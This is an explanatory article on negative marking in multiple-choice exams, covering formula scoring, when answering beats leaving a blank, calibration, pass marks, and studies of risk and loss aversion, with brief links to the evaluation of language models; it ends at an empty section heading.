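# Scoring rules that penalise guessing: optimal answering strategy, proper scoring rules, and the evaluation and training of language models

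## What is a guessing penalty, and how is it calculated?

A guessing penalty, also called negative marking, is a deduction for wrong answers on a test. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it, and a blank leaves it unchanged, so a test-taker who is unsure has to decide whether answering is worth the risk. Examiners have used guessing penalties on multiple-choice tests since the early 1900s. Some tests of language models now use the same arithmetic, since a model can also reply "I don't know" instead of answering.

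*Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988), a teaching module for people who write and mark tests, includes a short quiz. In the first question, students choose the capital of Burkina Faso from four options: Ouagadougou, Nouakchott, Douala and Cape Town. Suppose a student has no idea and picks one at random. Under number-right scoring, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. The student has a one in four chance of being right, so guessing earns a quarter of a point on average, which the student would give up by leaving the question blank.

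Now take off a third of a point for a wrong answer. The random pick is worth 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average, the same as a blank. A second student, who knows that Cape Town is in South Africa, has three options left, and a random pick among those is worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point. That student has partial knowledge: information that makes some options likelier than others without settling the answer. (Ouagadougou is correct, and Frary planted Cape Town as the option that people ought to rule out.)

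The 1/4 and 1/3 at the front of those sums are the probabilities that the chosen answer is correct, given what the test-taker knows. Each sum gives the expected score, which is the total of each possible score multiplied by its probability. The expected score is an average over many similar questions, so it can be a value like 1/9 that is impossible on a single question. Abstention means leaving a question blank or, for a language model, replying "I don't know". L is the penalty, in points lost per wrong answer, when a correct answer earns 1 and a blank earns 0.

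A test-taker doesn't know the true probability of being right and has to estimate it. Calibration is how well such estimates match the facts. Of the answers a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% are right. Poor calibration can lead to a bad decision even when the calculation is correct. With a penalty of 1.5 points, a student who feels 70% sure expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points by answering. If such answers are right only half the time, the student loses an average of 0.25 points on each one.

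### Where the formula comes from

When multiple-choice tests came into wide use, critics complained that people could score points by guessing. According to Frary, many educators considered those points undeserved. These educators also thought the scores were too high, since comparable short-answer tests produced lower ones. The remedy was to estimate how many points each person had gained by luck and subtract them.

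That estimate needs a theory of how people answer test questions. The early testers used a very simple one, in which a person either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options, with no partial knowledge.

Write C for the number of options per question, R for the number of right answers and W for the number of wrong ones. On this theory every wrong answer is a blind guess that failed. A blind guess fails C − 1 times for every time it succeeds, so W failures point to about W/(C − 1) successes hidden among the right answers. Subtracting them gives

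formula score = R − W/(C − 1).

Blanks count as neither right nor wrong. This is formula scoring.

In Frary's worked example, someone taking a 50-question test with five options per question gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. The deduction is 12/4 = 3, so the score is 25 − 3 = 22. Under the know-or-guess theory, this person knew 22 answers and guessed blindly on 15 questions, getting 3 of them right. A person who knows nothing and guesses every answer on a 40-question, four-option test should get about 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

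A marker can reach the same total one question at a time, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1/(C − 1) for a wrong answer. So formula scoring is a guessing penalty with L = 1/(C − 1), which is a full point on a true-false question, a third of a point with four options and a quarter with five. Marking each question separately also works for tests where the number of options varies. Before computers, marking this way was too laborious, so most formula-scored tests used the same number of options for every question.

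The penalty can change the ranking of test-takers only if some of them leave questions blank. If everyone answers all N questions, W = N − R and the formula score becomes (C × R − N)/(C − 1). This score rises with R, so it ranks test-takers in the same order as number-right scoring.

For most of its history, this procedure was justified only by the know-or-guess assumption. According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a Virginia Tech thesis, the psychometrician Frederic Lord did not offer a possible statistical justification until 1975. His justification also depends on an assumption about behaviour, that people leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random.

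### Why "correction for guessing" is a misnomer

The procedure was originally called the correction for guessing. Frary strongly objects to this name because it suggests that the 22 in the example is what the person would have scored if guessing had been impossible, which would be true only by coincidence.

The formula corrects too little for guessing when someone has partial knowledge. Suppose a person doesn't know the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three should give 5 right and 10 wrong, for a formula score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔. A true correction would bring this to zero, since every answer was a guess. The formula corrects too much when someone is firmly convinced of a wrong answer, because it deducts a fraction of a point to offset lucky guesses even though the person didn't guess.

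The correction also doesn't remove the effect of luck, because the deduction offsets blind guessing only on average. If someone guesses blindly on 15 five-option questions and gets 6 right, where 3 would be typical, the formula deducts 9/4 points for the 9 wrong answers and leaves a score of 3.75. Luckier guessers lose less to the deduction because they have fewer wrong answers.

A formula score also does not predict the result of a fill-in-the-blank test on the same material. People can recognise an answer on a list that they could not have produced unaided, and an examiner cannot work out how often that happened from the numbers of right and wrong answers.

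Formula scoring, with L = 1/(C − 1), only makes a blind guess worth zero points on average. "Guessing penalty" is therefore also a slightly loose name, since blind guessing loses points on average only when L is larger.

### Penalties and credit for blanks

An examiner who dislikes negative scores can create the same incentive by giving some credit for blank answers and none for wrong ones. Frary mentions a textbook by Ebel and Frisbie that describes this method.

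To see that the two versions match, start with the penalty scale, on which right, blank and wrong earn 1, 0 and −L. Add L to all three, which gives 1 + L, L and 0. Then divide by 1 + L:

right = 1, blank = L/(1 + L), wrong = 0.

We can call the middle value t. The conversion applies the same addition and division to every test-taker's score on every question, so it doesn't change anyone's rank or whether answering is better than leaving a blank. In Frary's example, L is 1/4, so t is 1/5. With 25 right answers and 13 blanks, the test-taker's score rises from 22 to 25 + 13 × 0.2 = 27.6 points.

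The rescaled version makes it easy to see what t means. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and a blank has a certain score of t. The two are equal when p = t, so t is the break-even confidence, the number on which the decision to answer turns. Under formula scoring it works out at exactly 1/C, the success rate of a blind guess. Larger penalties push it up:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Equivalent credit for a blank (t) |
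|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |

*Penalties in multiple-choice and true-false questions* makes the same point about exams in general, that changing the size of the penalty alters only the reward for unanswered questions. That reward equals the lowest possible score when there is no penalty and approaches the highest as the penalty grows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint that uses exam scoring to discuss how developers evaluate models, likewise treats penalties for errors and partial credit for abstaining as equivalent. The equivalence applies to expected scores, so it doesn't guarantee that people will behave the same way when a wrong answer loses them a point as when it loses them the credit for abstaining.

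### Which exams use penalties

The SAT, the American college admission test, was for a long time the best-known test with a guessing penalty. It deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, as Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed* reported. The questions had five options, so this was exactly the formula-scoring penalty. On 5 March 2014 the College Board (2014), which runs the test, announced that a redesigned SAT would drop the deduction, calling the new rule simpler and more transparent. Students first took the redesigned test in spring 2016. The redesign also cut the options from five to four, as Education Week (2014) reported, so formula scoring would have required a penalty of a third of a point.

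The Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), used for admission to graduate school, dropped the penalty in two steps, in 1981 and 2017. Wild, Swinton and Wallmark (1982) report in *A Summary of the Research Leading to the Revision of the Format* that the GRE Board moved its Aptitude Test, the forerunner of today's General Test, to number-right scoring in October 1981 but kept formula scoring for the Advanced Tests in particular subjects. One argument for the difference was that no student would have studied everything an Advanced Test covers, so students would have more opportunities to guess at random. The Advanced Tests, later called Subject Tests, kept a quarter-point penalty until September 2017, according to Shurts (2017) in *Update from the TOEFL and GRE Programs at ETS*, a presentation from the company that runs the GRE.

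ETS's *Mathematics Test Practice Book* (2008) shows how the GRE guessing penalty worked. It describes a test of 66 five-option questions and lists several ways to get a raw score of 28. A student could answer 28 questions correctly and leave 38 blank. Another could get 32 right and 15 wrong and leave 19 blank, since 32 − 15/4 = 28.25, which rounds to 28. Under number-right scoring, the second student would have scored four points higher than the first.

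In India, some very large exams still penalise wrong answers. One is the Joint Entrance Examination (Main), or JEE Main, which selects students for engineering colleges. The National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin* (2025) for the 2026 exam gives 4 marks for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. Dividing by four puts this on the usual scale, with L = 1/4 and t = 1/5. On a question with four options, this penalty is a little lighter than formula scoring, and a blind guess still gains an average of a quarter of a mark on the exam's original scale. If two candidates have equal total and subject scores, the one with the lower ratio of wrong to right answers ranks higher, so errors can count a second time. Careers360's *JEE Main 2027 Marking Scheme Explained by NTA* (2026) reports the same +4 and −1 for the 2027 exam.

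JEE marking isn't uniform, though. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), which tests language models on JEE problems, describes a scheme of +3, −1 and 0 for questions with a single correct option, which makes L 1/3. On questions with several correct options, selecting any wrong one loses 2 marks and an incomplete but correct selection earns partial marks, so a single L no longer describes them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists other exams that use or have used penalties, including India's NEET and GATE, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America and, in earlier years, the American AP tests.

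JEE Main also has questions for which the know-or-guess theory can't be used to set the penalty. Five of the 25 questions in each of mathematics, physics and chemistry require the candidate to type in a whole number, and the National Testing Agency deducts a mark for errors there as well. With no list of options, there is no C to put into the formula, and a blind guess would hardly ever succeed. The deduction therefore penalises errors themselves rather than cancelling marks gained by luck, and the examiner has to choose its size on other grounds.

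## When should a test-taker answer, and when leave a blank?

On each question, a test-taker has to pick the best answer and then decide whether to give it. Since every right answer earns the same credit and every wrong one receives the same penalty, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. For someone who wants the highest expected score, whether to give it depends on the penalty L and the probability p that the answer is right.

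### The break-even rule

An answer earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

A blank scores 0. Answering is therefore better when p is greater than L(1 − p). Adding Lp to both sides gives p(1 + L) > L, and so the rule is to

answer when p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is t, the same break-even confidence that comes from giving credit for blanks. The rule is easier to remember as odds, since p exceeds t exactly when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed L. With a penalty of 3, an answer is worth giving if it is more than three times as likely to be right as wrong.

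The expected gain from answering also equals (1 + L)(p − t). A heavier penalty therefore raises the break-even point, t, and increases the expected loss from answering when p is below it. The last four columns below give the average gain or loss from an answer with a 25%, 50%, 80% or 95% chance of being right.

| L | t | 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
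| 1/4 | 20% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −4.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

On average, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns about three quarters of a point under the usual exam penalties, but loses one point when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 9.

The rule applies to each question separately. The expected total is the sum of the expected scores on each question, so someone who cares only about the expected total has no reason to change strategy after a good or bad start.

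Some questions have more than two possible outcomes. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* describes JEE questions that can have several correct options. The full correct set earns 4 marks, an incomplete set earns 1 mark for each correct option, and an answer with any wrong option loses 2. Suppose a candidate is certain that A is correct and that C and D are wrong, but is unsure about B. Selecting A alone earns 4 marks if B is wrong and 1 if B is correct. Selecting both A and B earns 4 marks if B is correct and loses 2 if B is wrong. The two choices have the same expected score when B has a two-thirds chance of being correct, so the candidate should add B only if its chance is higher than that.

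### Why answering never loses under formula scoring

Formula scoring has a surprising property: on average, a test-taker never gains anything by leaving a blank. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a question has C options and exactly one is correct. The test-taker's probabilities for the options add up to 1, so their average is 1/C. The largest number in a list can't be smaller than the average, so the likeliest option has a probability of at least 1/C. Under formula scoring, 1/C is also the break-even confidence. The expected gain from choosing the likeliest option is

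C/(C − 1) × (p − 1/C),

which is never negative. It is zero only if every option seems exactly as likely as every other.

A test-taker can gain by answering even without ruling out any options. A VoxEU column about university entrance exams quotes typical SAT advice to never guess randomly, but to guess if you can eliminate at least one option. The column objects that options can all be plausible without being equally plausible. If four options seem 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% likely, the test-taker can't eliminate any, but choosing the likeliest still gains 0.07 points on average.

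Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, a report for the US Air Force, illustrated the same result with a triangle. Each point in the triangle represents a person's beliefs about a three-option question. The corners represent certainty in one option, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. They marked which action gives the highest expected score at each point. Under number-right scoring, the triangle divides into three equal regions, one for each answer. Formula scoring changes only the centre point, where skipping ties with the three answers.

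A region where skipping is strictly better appears only when L is larger than 1/(C − 1). Massengill and Shuford looked at scoring systems that give more than half a point for a blank, which is enough to create such a region even on a true-false question. On a three-option question, with 3/4 of a point for a blank (equivalent to L = 3), answering is best only in small triangles at the corners, and skipping is best in the remaining 13/16 of the area.

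Even a smaller increase in the penalty changes the advice. If a wrong answer on a four-option question loses half a point instead of a third, the break-even confidence rises from 1/4 to 1/3. A blind guess then loses an eighth of a point on average. Guessing after eliminating one option breaks even on average, and guessing after eliminating two gains an average of a quarter of a point.

The proof also requires a list of options. When people must produce their own answer, the probabilities of the answers they think of may add up to less than 1, because they may not have thought of the right one. Massengill and Shuford used this case to correct the common belief that nobody can guess on a fill-in-the-blank test. A student who thinks of one possible answer may have little confidence in it and still has to decide whether to write it down.

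JEE Main has questions of both kinds, with the same penalty, L = 1/4, and so the same break-even confidence of 20%. On its four-option questions, the most likely option always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a candidate should answer every one. On the questions that ask for a typed number, a candidate whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right would lose an eighth of a point on average by answering, and should leave the question blank.

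### Instructions not to guess

For years after formula scoring came into use, examiners commonly told test-takers not to guess if they were unsure. Frary reports that the psychometrician Frederick Davis challenged this in 1967, because people who ignored the instruction would probably score higher than equally able people who followed it.

The earlier case of 15 four-option questions with one eliminated option on each shows how much obedience can cost. A student who follows the instruction leaves all 15 blank and gives up the 1⅔ points that guessing would bring on average. More generally, if n of the C options remain and seem equally likely, guessing gains an average of

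(C − n)/(n(C − 1))

points per question, which here is 1/9. In another of Frary's exercises, a student can eliminate two of the five options on each of 24 questions. The formula gives a gain of 1/6 per question, or 4 points in all.

These are averages, but the student in the 15-question case has about a 21% chance of getting three or fewer answers right, and would then lose more marks than they gain.

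The student doesn't have to be certain about the eliminated option either. If that option is wrong with probability e, a random pick among the other three is right with probability e/3, which beats the break-even confidence of 1/4 whenever e is above 3/4. An option chosen blindly would be wrong three times out of four anyway, so any real knowledge is enough to make guessing worthwhile. But as Frary points out, a student who has confidently eliminated the correct answer will guess among wrong ones and lose points, so a timid student who has the same false belief but leaves a blank scores higher.

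Davis proposed telling test-takers to answer even when unsure, especially if they can eliminate an option or have a hunch, but to omit a question rather than guess wildly among all the options. Frary found that by 1988 almost all instructions for formula-scored tests encouraged guessing after eliminating an option. This advice fits the mathematics well, and following its one warning, against wild guessing, does not change the expected score.

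The psychologists David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel thought the problem lay in the scoring formula as well as the wording. In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), they showed that under formula scoring, a rational test-taker who wants the highest expected score should regard answering as at least as good as omitting. An examiner's warning against guessing can therefore lower test-takers' expected scores but never raise them. They wrote that guessing "is bad for test makers, not necessarily for test takers" (quoted in Andrà and Magnano, 2011, *Multiple-choice math tests*). To discourage guessing, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to exceed 1/(C − 1), where C is the number of options.

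Examiners could give better instructions, as Davis did. Budescu and Bar-Hillel doubted that this would be enough, since test-takers misjudge probabilities and may want something other than the highest expected score. They thought that even the advice to answer when one has partial knowledge was problematic, though generally beneficial. They preferred number-right scoring, under which the right instruction is to answer everything, whatever a person's confidence or attitude to risk. *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, 2004) calls formula scoring an irrational practice that does not get rid of the guessing problem.

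Andrà and Magnano, mathematicians at the University of Turin, also dispute the idea that penalties protect honest students. They write that many Italian teachers consider guessing unfair because a guesser can outscore an equally skilled but more honest candidate. Formula scoring still allows the result it was supposed to prevent, because the best strategy is to guess whenever an option can be excluded. A student who honestly leaves a blank when unable to solve the problem scores lower than a clever guesser. They add that working out an answer by exclusion is a reasonable use of the information in the question, so it is odd to call it cheating.

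If everybody followed the best strategy, formula scoring would make little difference to average results. Suppose someone knows 25 answers on a 40-question, four-option test and has no idea about the other 15. Under number-right scoring, this person guesses on all 15 and has an expected score of 28.75. Under formula scoring, the expected score is 25, with or without the guesses. Converting 28.75 to the formula scale also gives 25, so on average the two scores carry the same information. However, the penalty lets the test-taker skip the 15 random guesses without lowering their expected score. That could make scores less dependent on luck, provided that people leave blank only the questions on which they know nothing.

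### When the penalty is too light to matter

Some examiners set penalties lower than the formula requires. *Shut Up And Guess*, a 2009 LessWrong essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, describes exams from his postgraduate course. Each had 150 true-false questions, scored 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "don't know" and −1/2 for a wrong answer. Formula scoring would deduct a full point for a wrong true-false answer. The half-point penalty lowers the break-even confidence to 1/3, so even a coin toss, with a 1/2 chance of being right, gains points on average.

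A blind guess on these exams gains an average of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 points. Someone who has no idea about 30 questions therefore gains an average of 7.5 points, or 5% of the available marks, by guessing on all of them.

The risk of losing points is small. With R right answers out of 30, the net result is R − (30 − R)/2, which is negative only when R is 9 or less. A fair coin comes up heads nine times or fewer in 30 tosses about 2% of the time. About 80% of the time, the guesser gains between 3 and 12 points. Some of Alexander's classmates, whom he could not persuade to guess, worried about getting all 30 wrong, but the chance of that is about one in a billion.

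A single guess on the same exam is much riskier, since it loses half a point half the time. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of guesses, while the typical swing around that average grows only with the square root of that number. A student who considers each question separately will therefore see guessing as far riskier than one who considers the total score.

### When confidence is misplaced

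So far p has been both the test-taker's confidence and the real chance of being right. The strategy can fail badly when the two differ. With L = 1, someone who feels 80% sure of each answer but gets only 40% right expects to gain 0.6 points per question but actually loses an average of 0.2 (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2).

Underconfidence can lower a score just as much as overconfidence. Someone who feels 40% sure of their answers but is right 80% of the time leaves those questions blank and gives up an average of 0.6 points on each.

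Misjudging the chance of being correct leads to a wrong decision only if the break-even confidence lies between the believed chance and the actual one. With L = 1, a person who feels 95% sure and is correct 60% of the time is badly calibrated but still gains on average by answering. With L = 9, the same person would lose an average of 3 points per answer. A heavier penalty therefore requires people to judge high probabilities accurately, because the difference between 85% and 95% can determine whether they should answer.

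The result that answering never lowers the expected score under formula scoring has the same limitation. It relies on the test-taker's own probabilities, which may not match how often they are right. The design of exam questions can make the mismatch worse. Andrà and Magnano note that examiners often base the wrong options in mathematics questions on common misconceptions or calculation errors. A student who makes the expected error finds their result among the options and feels sure of it. If students are right only 10% of the time on a four-option question of this kind, they lose an average of 0.2 points by answering (0.1 − 0.9/3 = −0.2), while students who guess blindly break even on average.

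*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* separates two skills that an exam with negative marking requires: assessing one's own confidence and deciding whether to answer. The decision is a simple calculation once test-takers have a reliable estimate of their confidence, but getting that estimate is most of the difficulty.

### Pass marks

Many people who take exams want to pass rather than maximise their expected score, so a point that makes no difference to passing may be worth nothing to them.

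Suppose a candidate needs 60 points to pass a formula-scored exam and has one four-option question left. A right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts a third of a point. The table shows what the candidate should do if they know their score so far and care only about passing.

| Score so far | If right | If wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58⅔ | 59⅔, fail | 58⅓, fail | Makes no difference |
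| 59⅔ | 60⅔, pass | 59⅓, fail | Answer |
| 60 | 61, pass | 59⅔, fail | Leave blank |
| 60⅓ | 61⅓, pass | 60, pass | Makes no difference |

The candidate on 59⅔ fails with a blank, so even a blind guess is worth making, however large the penalty, because it raises the chance of passing from zero to 25%. The candidate on 60 has already passed and should leave a blank even when 95% sure, because answering would add a 5% chance of failure for no benefit. If they wanted the highest expected score instead, both would have the same break-even confidence of 25%.

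If the candidate on 59⅔ has several questions left and no idea about any of them, the best plan is to guess on exactly three. One guess gives a 25% chance of passing, two give 44% and three give 58%. With three guesses, one right answer is still enough, because one right and two wrong add exactly the missing third of a point. A fourth guess lowers the chance to 26%, because the candidate then needs two right answers. Further guesses never raise it above 58%.

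The same reasoning applies to the exams in *Shut Up And Guess*, where students needed more than half the marks, or over 75 points, to pass. A student with a secure 70 points and 30 unknown questions is certain to fail if they leave them blank, but has about a 71% chance of passing if they guess on all of them. A student with a secure 76 has already passed, and guessing on all 30 would create a 2% chance of failing. Alexander accepts in a footnote that refusing to guess might be rational for someone in that position who cares a great deal about passing and hardly at all about a higher grade, but adds that no one could calculate their grade so precisely. This uncertainty reduces the difference between the choices facing students just above and just below the pass mark, because each has some chance of being on the other side.

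Romm, Schoer and Kika, in *A test taker's gamble* (2019), built these incentives into an experiment with economics students in Johannesburg. The students began a ten-question test with 35, 47, 53 or 65 points. A right answer added 2 points and a wrong one took off 1, so with three options per question, a blind guess gained nothing on average. The researchers paid 1 rand per point, plus 50 rand for finishing on 50 or more. Nine of the ten questions were deliberately unanswerable, so any answer to them was a blind guess.

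For a student who starts on 53 and gets the one answerable question right, guessing on the other nine doesn't raise the score on average and carries a 14% chance of losing the bonus, so this student should leave them blank. A student on 47 can't reach 50 without guessing. A student on 65 can't fall below 50, so the bonus gives no reason either way. A student on 35 who guesses on all nine reaches 50 only about once in a thousand tries, so the bonus gives only a tiny reason to guess. The students on 53 guessed least, as expected, but those on 35 guessed most, which such a small incentive can't explain.

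### Contests where only the top rank pays

A contest with a single prize is like an exam whose pass mark is the best score among the other entrants. That mark is usually well above what an average entrant can expect, and there is no reward for coming close. In his self-test, Frary advises someone who needs a score much higher than their ability would predict on a formula-scored exam to guess at every opportunity, regardless of knowledge.

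To see why, suppose 100 candidates take a formula-scored test of 100 four-option questions. Each knows the same 80 answers and has no idea about the other 20. If they all leave those 20 blank, they tie on 80 and each has a 1% chance of winning a draw for the prize. If only one candidate instead guesses blindly on one question, that candidate has a 25% chance of finishing alone in first place. With three guesses, the chance is 58%.

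Raising the penalty doesn't remove this temptation. If the examiner took off 9 points for a wrong answer, a blind guess would lose an average of 6.5 points, but a single guess would still win the prize a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the candidate would finish last instead of sharing first place, which would have given them only a 1% chance of winning. The penalty deters guessing only if candidates care where they finish when they don't win.

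The other 99 candidates can work this out too. If they all start guessing, a score of 80 will almost certainly not be enough, and a candidate who wants to win has to take even more risk. The top score then goes to someone who was both able and lucky. A candidate with a comfortable lead, like one who has already reached the pass mark, should avoid any bet that could lose that lead.

### Risk-averse candidates

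Pass marks, prizes and caution all fit into one formula. Let v(s) be how much a test-taker values a final score of s. On the last question, with s points so far, answering is better when p is greater than

[v(s) − v(s − L)] / [v(s + 1) − v(s − L)].

If each point has the same value, this reduces to L/(1 + L). For someone who cares only about passing, v is 1 at or above the pass mark and 0 below it. The formula then gives a required confidence of 0 for the candidate on 59⅔ and 1 for the candidate on 60.

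A risk-averse person values each extra point less than the one before, so losing a point hurts more than gaining one helps. Suppose v is the square root of the score and L is 1. A person with 1 point would finish with 2 after a right answer, 1 after a blank and 0 after a wrong answer, and would value these scores at 1.41, 1 and 0. They should answer only if their confidence is at least 1/1.41, or 71%, compared with 50% under the ordinary rule. On a long exam the effect nearly vanishes, because one question is a small part of the total. With 49 points so far, the same person needs a confidence of only 50.3%. This kind of risk aversion can't explain why someone would leave many promising questions blank on a long test, unless a pass mark or something similar makes a few points unusually important.

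Loss aversion can have a larger effect. A loss-averse person compares each outcome with the current score and gives losses extra weight, however high that score is. If losing one point feels as bad as gaining two feels good, L effectively doubles. On a four-option question with formula scoring, the required confidence rises from 25% to 40%. On Alexander's true-false exams it rises from 1/3 to exactly 1/2, so a blind guess no longer looks attractive. Alexander blamed loss aversion for his classmates' refusal to guess, and this calculation is consistent with that explanation if they judged each question separately. Someone who considered all 30 guesses together would see only a 2% chance of a net loss, and doubling the weight of that loss would hardly change the decision.

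*On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that taking points off for errors and giving credit for blanks lead to the same decisions only for people who are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the expected score. With a penalty of 1, the square-root candidate on 1 point needs a confidence of 71% to answer. With the equivalent credit of half a point for a blank, the possible scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, and the required confidence falls to 54%. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is smaller under the credit, so answering is less of a gamble. An examiner can adjust the two methods so that they match even for risk-averse people, but the simple conversion t = L/(1 + L) doesn't achieve this.

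Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016), in *Hit or Miss?*, model the Turkish university entrance exam, which had five options per question and deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. In the model, a student forms an impression of how right each option looks, turns the five impressions into probabilities, and answers if the most likely option's probability is above a personal cutoff. This single number describes the student's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral student has a cutoff of 20%, the break-even confidence, and a more risk-averse student has a higher one. Cutoffs below 20% would make no difference, because the most likely of five options always has a probability of at least 20%, so students who enjoy risk and students who are indifferent to it both answer every question.

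A little extra caution loses a student few points. The extra questions a student skips by raising the cutoff from 20% to 25% each had an expected gain of at most 1.25 × 0.05, or about 0.06 points. Able students rarely meet such questions, because they are usually more than 25% sure of one of the answers. In the model of Akyol and colleagues, students in the top half by ability lose almost nothing from the higher cutoff. Weaker students, who have more questions in that range, lose more, as does anyone whose cutoff is much higher.

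The economists expect attitudes to risk to vary among candidates. Candidates needed 120 points to apply for four-year university programmes, so students just short of that score might welcome a gamble. Where the available universities were similar in quality, extra points would bring little benefit, and students would have less reason to take risks. According to VoxEU's column, a top student may fear losing the fraction of a point that separates a leading university from the next one, while a weaker student who would miss admission with an average result has little to lose by guessing.

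## How do people respond to guessing penalties?

People who face a guessing penalty often leave questions blank even when answering would raise their expected score. There are at least three possible reasons. Risk-averse students prefer a certain zero to a gamble, even one that favours them. Students with low confidence underestimate how likely their answers are to be right. And students who misunderstand the rule may not realise that a guess is worth making. All three lead to blank answers, so to tell them apart researchers also have to measure things like how sure people feel, how they treat other gambles, or what they do when wrong answers carry no penalty.

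A candidate who has already reached the pass mark may do better to skip a question, so not every blank is a mistake. An experimenter can rule out such reasons for skipping by paying people a fixed amount for each point.

### Skipped questions that people could have answered

Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, did this with 406 people at a Harvard laboratory. They took a test of 20 history questions from SAT practice papers, and those whose test counted for payment got 50 cents a point. Baldiga removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four. For 304 of the participants, a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point. With that penalty, even a blind guess gains a sixteenth of a point on average, so anyone who wanted the highest expected score should have answered every question.

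Of the 102 people who faced no penalty, 101 answered every question. Under the penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84. Baldiga later gave everyone the same questions again and required an answer to each. People got 39.1% of the questions they had skipped earlier right, well above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Answering would therefore have earned them about 0.24 points more per skipped question on average. Seeing the questions a second time doesn't seem to explain this accuracy, since the groups without a penalty did no better the second time.

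In the second round, participants also reported their confidence in each answer. Baldiga told them that a robot with randomly chosen accuracy might answer in their place, and asked how accurate it would have to be before they preferred its answer to their own. Participants did best by reporting their true confidence, because understating it could let a less accurate robot answer for them, and overstating it could make them reject a more accurate one.

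Low confidence is an unlikely explanation for the skipping. Participants put their chances of being right on the questions they had skipped at 54% to 62% on average, depending on the group. That is far above both the break-even confidence of 20% and their actual success rate. They may have felt less sure when they first skipped, since they gave these figures only after having to choose an answer. But men and women with the same knowledge reported similar confidence, so confidence can't account for the difference between them.

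To measure attitudes to risk, Baldiga offered people 20 gambles on random numbers, with the same gains and losses as the test questions. One gamble had a 30% chance of winning a point and a 70% chance of losing a quarter of a point, for an average gain of an eighth of a point. About 65% of men and 80% of women turned it down. People who were more cautious with the gambles also skipped more questions, so risk aversion explains some of the skipping.

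Among people with the same knowledge, women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to skip a question. Controlling for confidence and the riskiest gamble each person accepted reduced this gap to about 4 points. According to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, risk preferences explain less than half of the gap. People also took more risks on the test than in the random-number gambles. When they were about 30% sure of an answer, both men and women skipped less than half the time.

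Some participants were told that the questions came from real SAT practice tests and received their scores on the SAT's 800-point scale. Under the penalty, they left an average of 1.62 questions blank, compared with 2.87 for the other participants, even though the extra pressure might have made them more cautious. Baldiga thinks the mention of the SAT may have reminded them of the standard advice to guess after eliminating an option. If so, some of the other group's blanks came from not having a good strategy in mind, which is closer to misunderstanding than to fear of risk.

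### Loss aversion

Every gamble in Baldiga's study risked losing points, so the results can't separate a general dislike of risk from a dislike of losses. Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2020), in *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, measured the two separately. They offered economics students a series of coin flips that would win them 4 euros or lose them between 0.60 and 4 euros. In another series, where the students could not lose money, they chose between a sure payment and an even chance of 4 euros or nothing. Three months later, the students sat an exam with four options per question. It gave 3 points for a right answer, 1 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence was one third.

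Suppose a student accepts the coin flip when she could lose 2.40 euros but refuses when she could lose 3. By the researchers' measure, losses weigh 4/2.40, or about 1.67, times as much for her as gains. She now comes to an exam question and is 40% sure of the answer. Answering is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average, which beats the 1 point for a blank. But if she thinks of that 1 point as already hers, a right answer gains her 2 points and a wrong one loses her 1. The answer then feels worth

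0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1.67 = −0.2,

and she leaves the question blank. She would need to be about 45% sure before answering. The exam never takes a point away from anybody, so giving credit for blanks instead of deducting marks doesn't necessarily get rid of loss aversion.

Among 646 students, the more loss-averse ones answered fewer questions and scored lower. Risk aversion, measured by the gambles in which students could not lose money, had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the two attitudes differ, and that a choice about a few euros can predict behaviour in an important exam months later.

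It is harder to establish that loss aversion caused the lower scores, because loss-averse students might simply know less. Karle and colleagues tested this by checking how often students were right when they did answer. This accuracy should be higher for students who skip out of caution, because they answer only the questions they know better, and lower for students who skip because they know less. The researchers found the higher accuracy that caution would produce, but only among students whose main subject was neither business nor economics. Many of the business and economics students answered all or nearly all the questions, so any effect of caution would have been hard to detect.

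On average, men answered 25.3 of the 29 valid questions and women 22.2, and loss aversion explained part of this difference. The following year the exam gave no credit for blanks, and the gap was much smaller.

### How the wording of the rule matters

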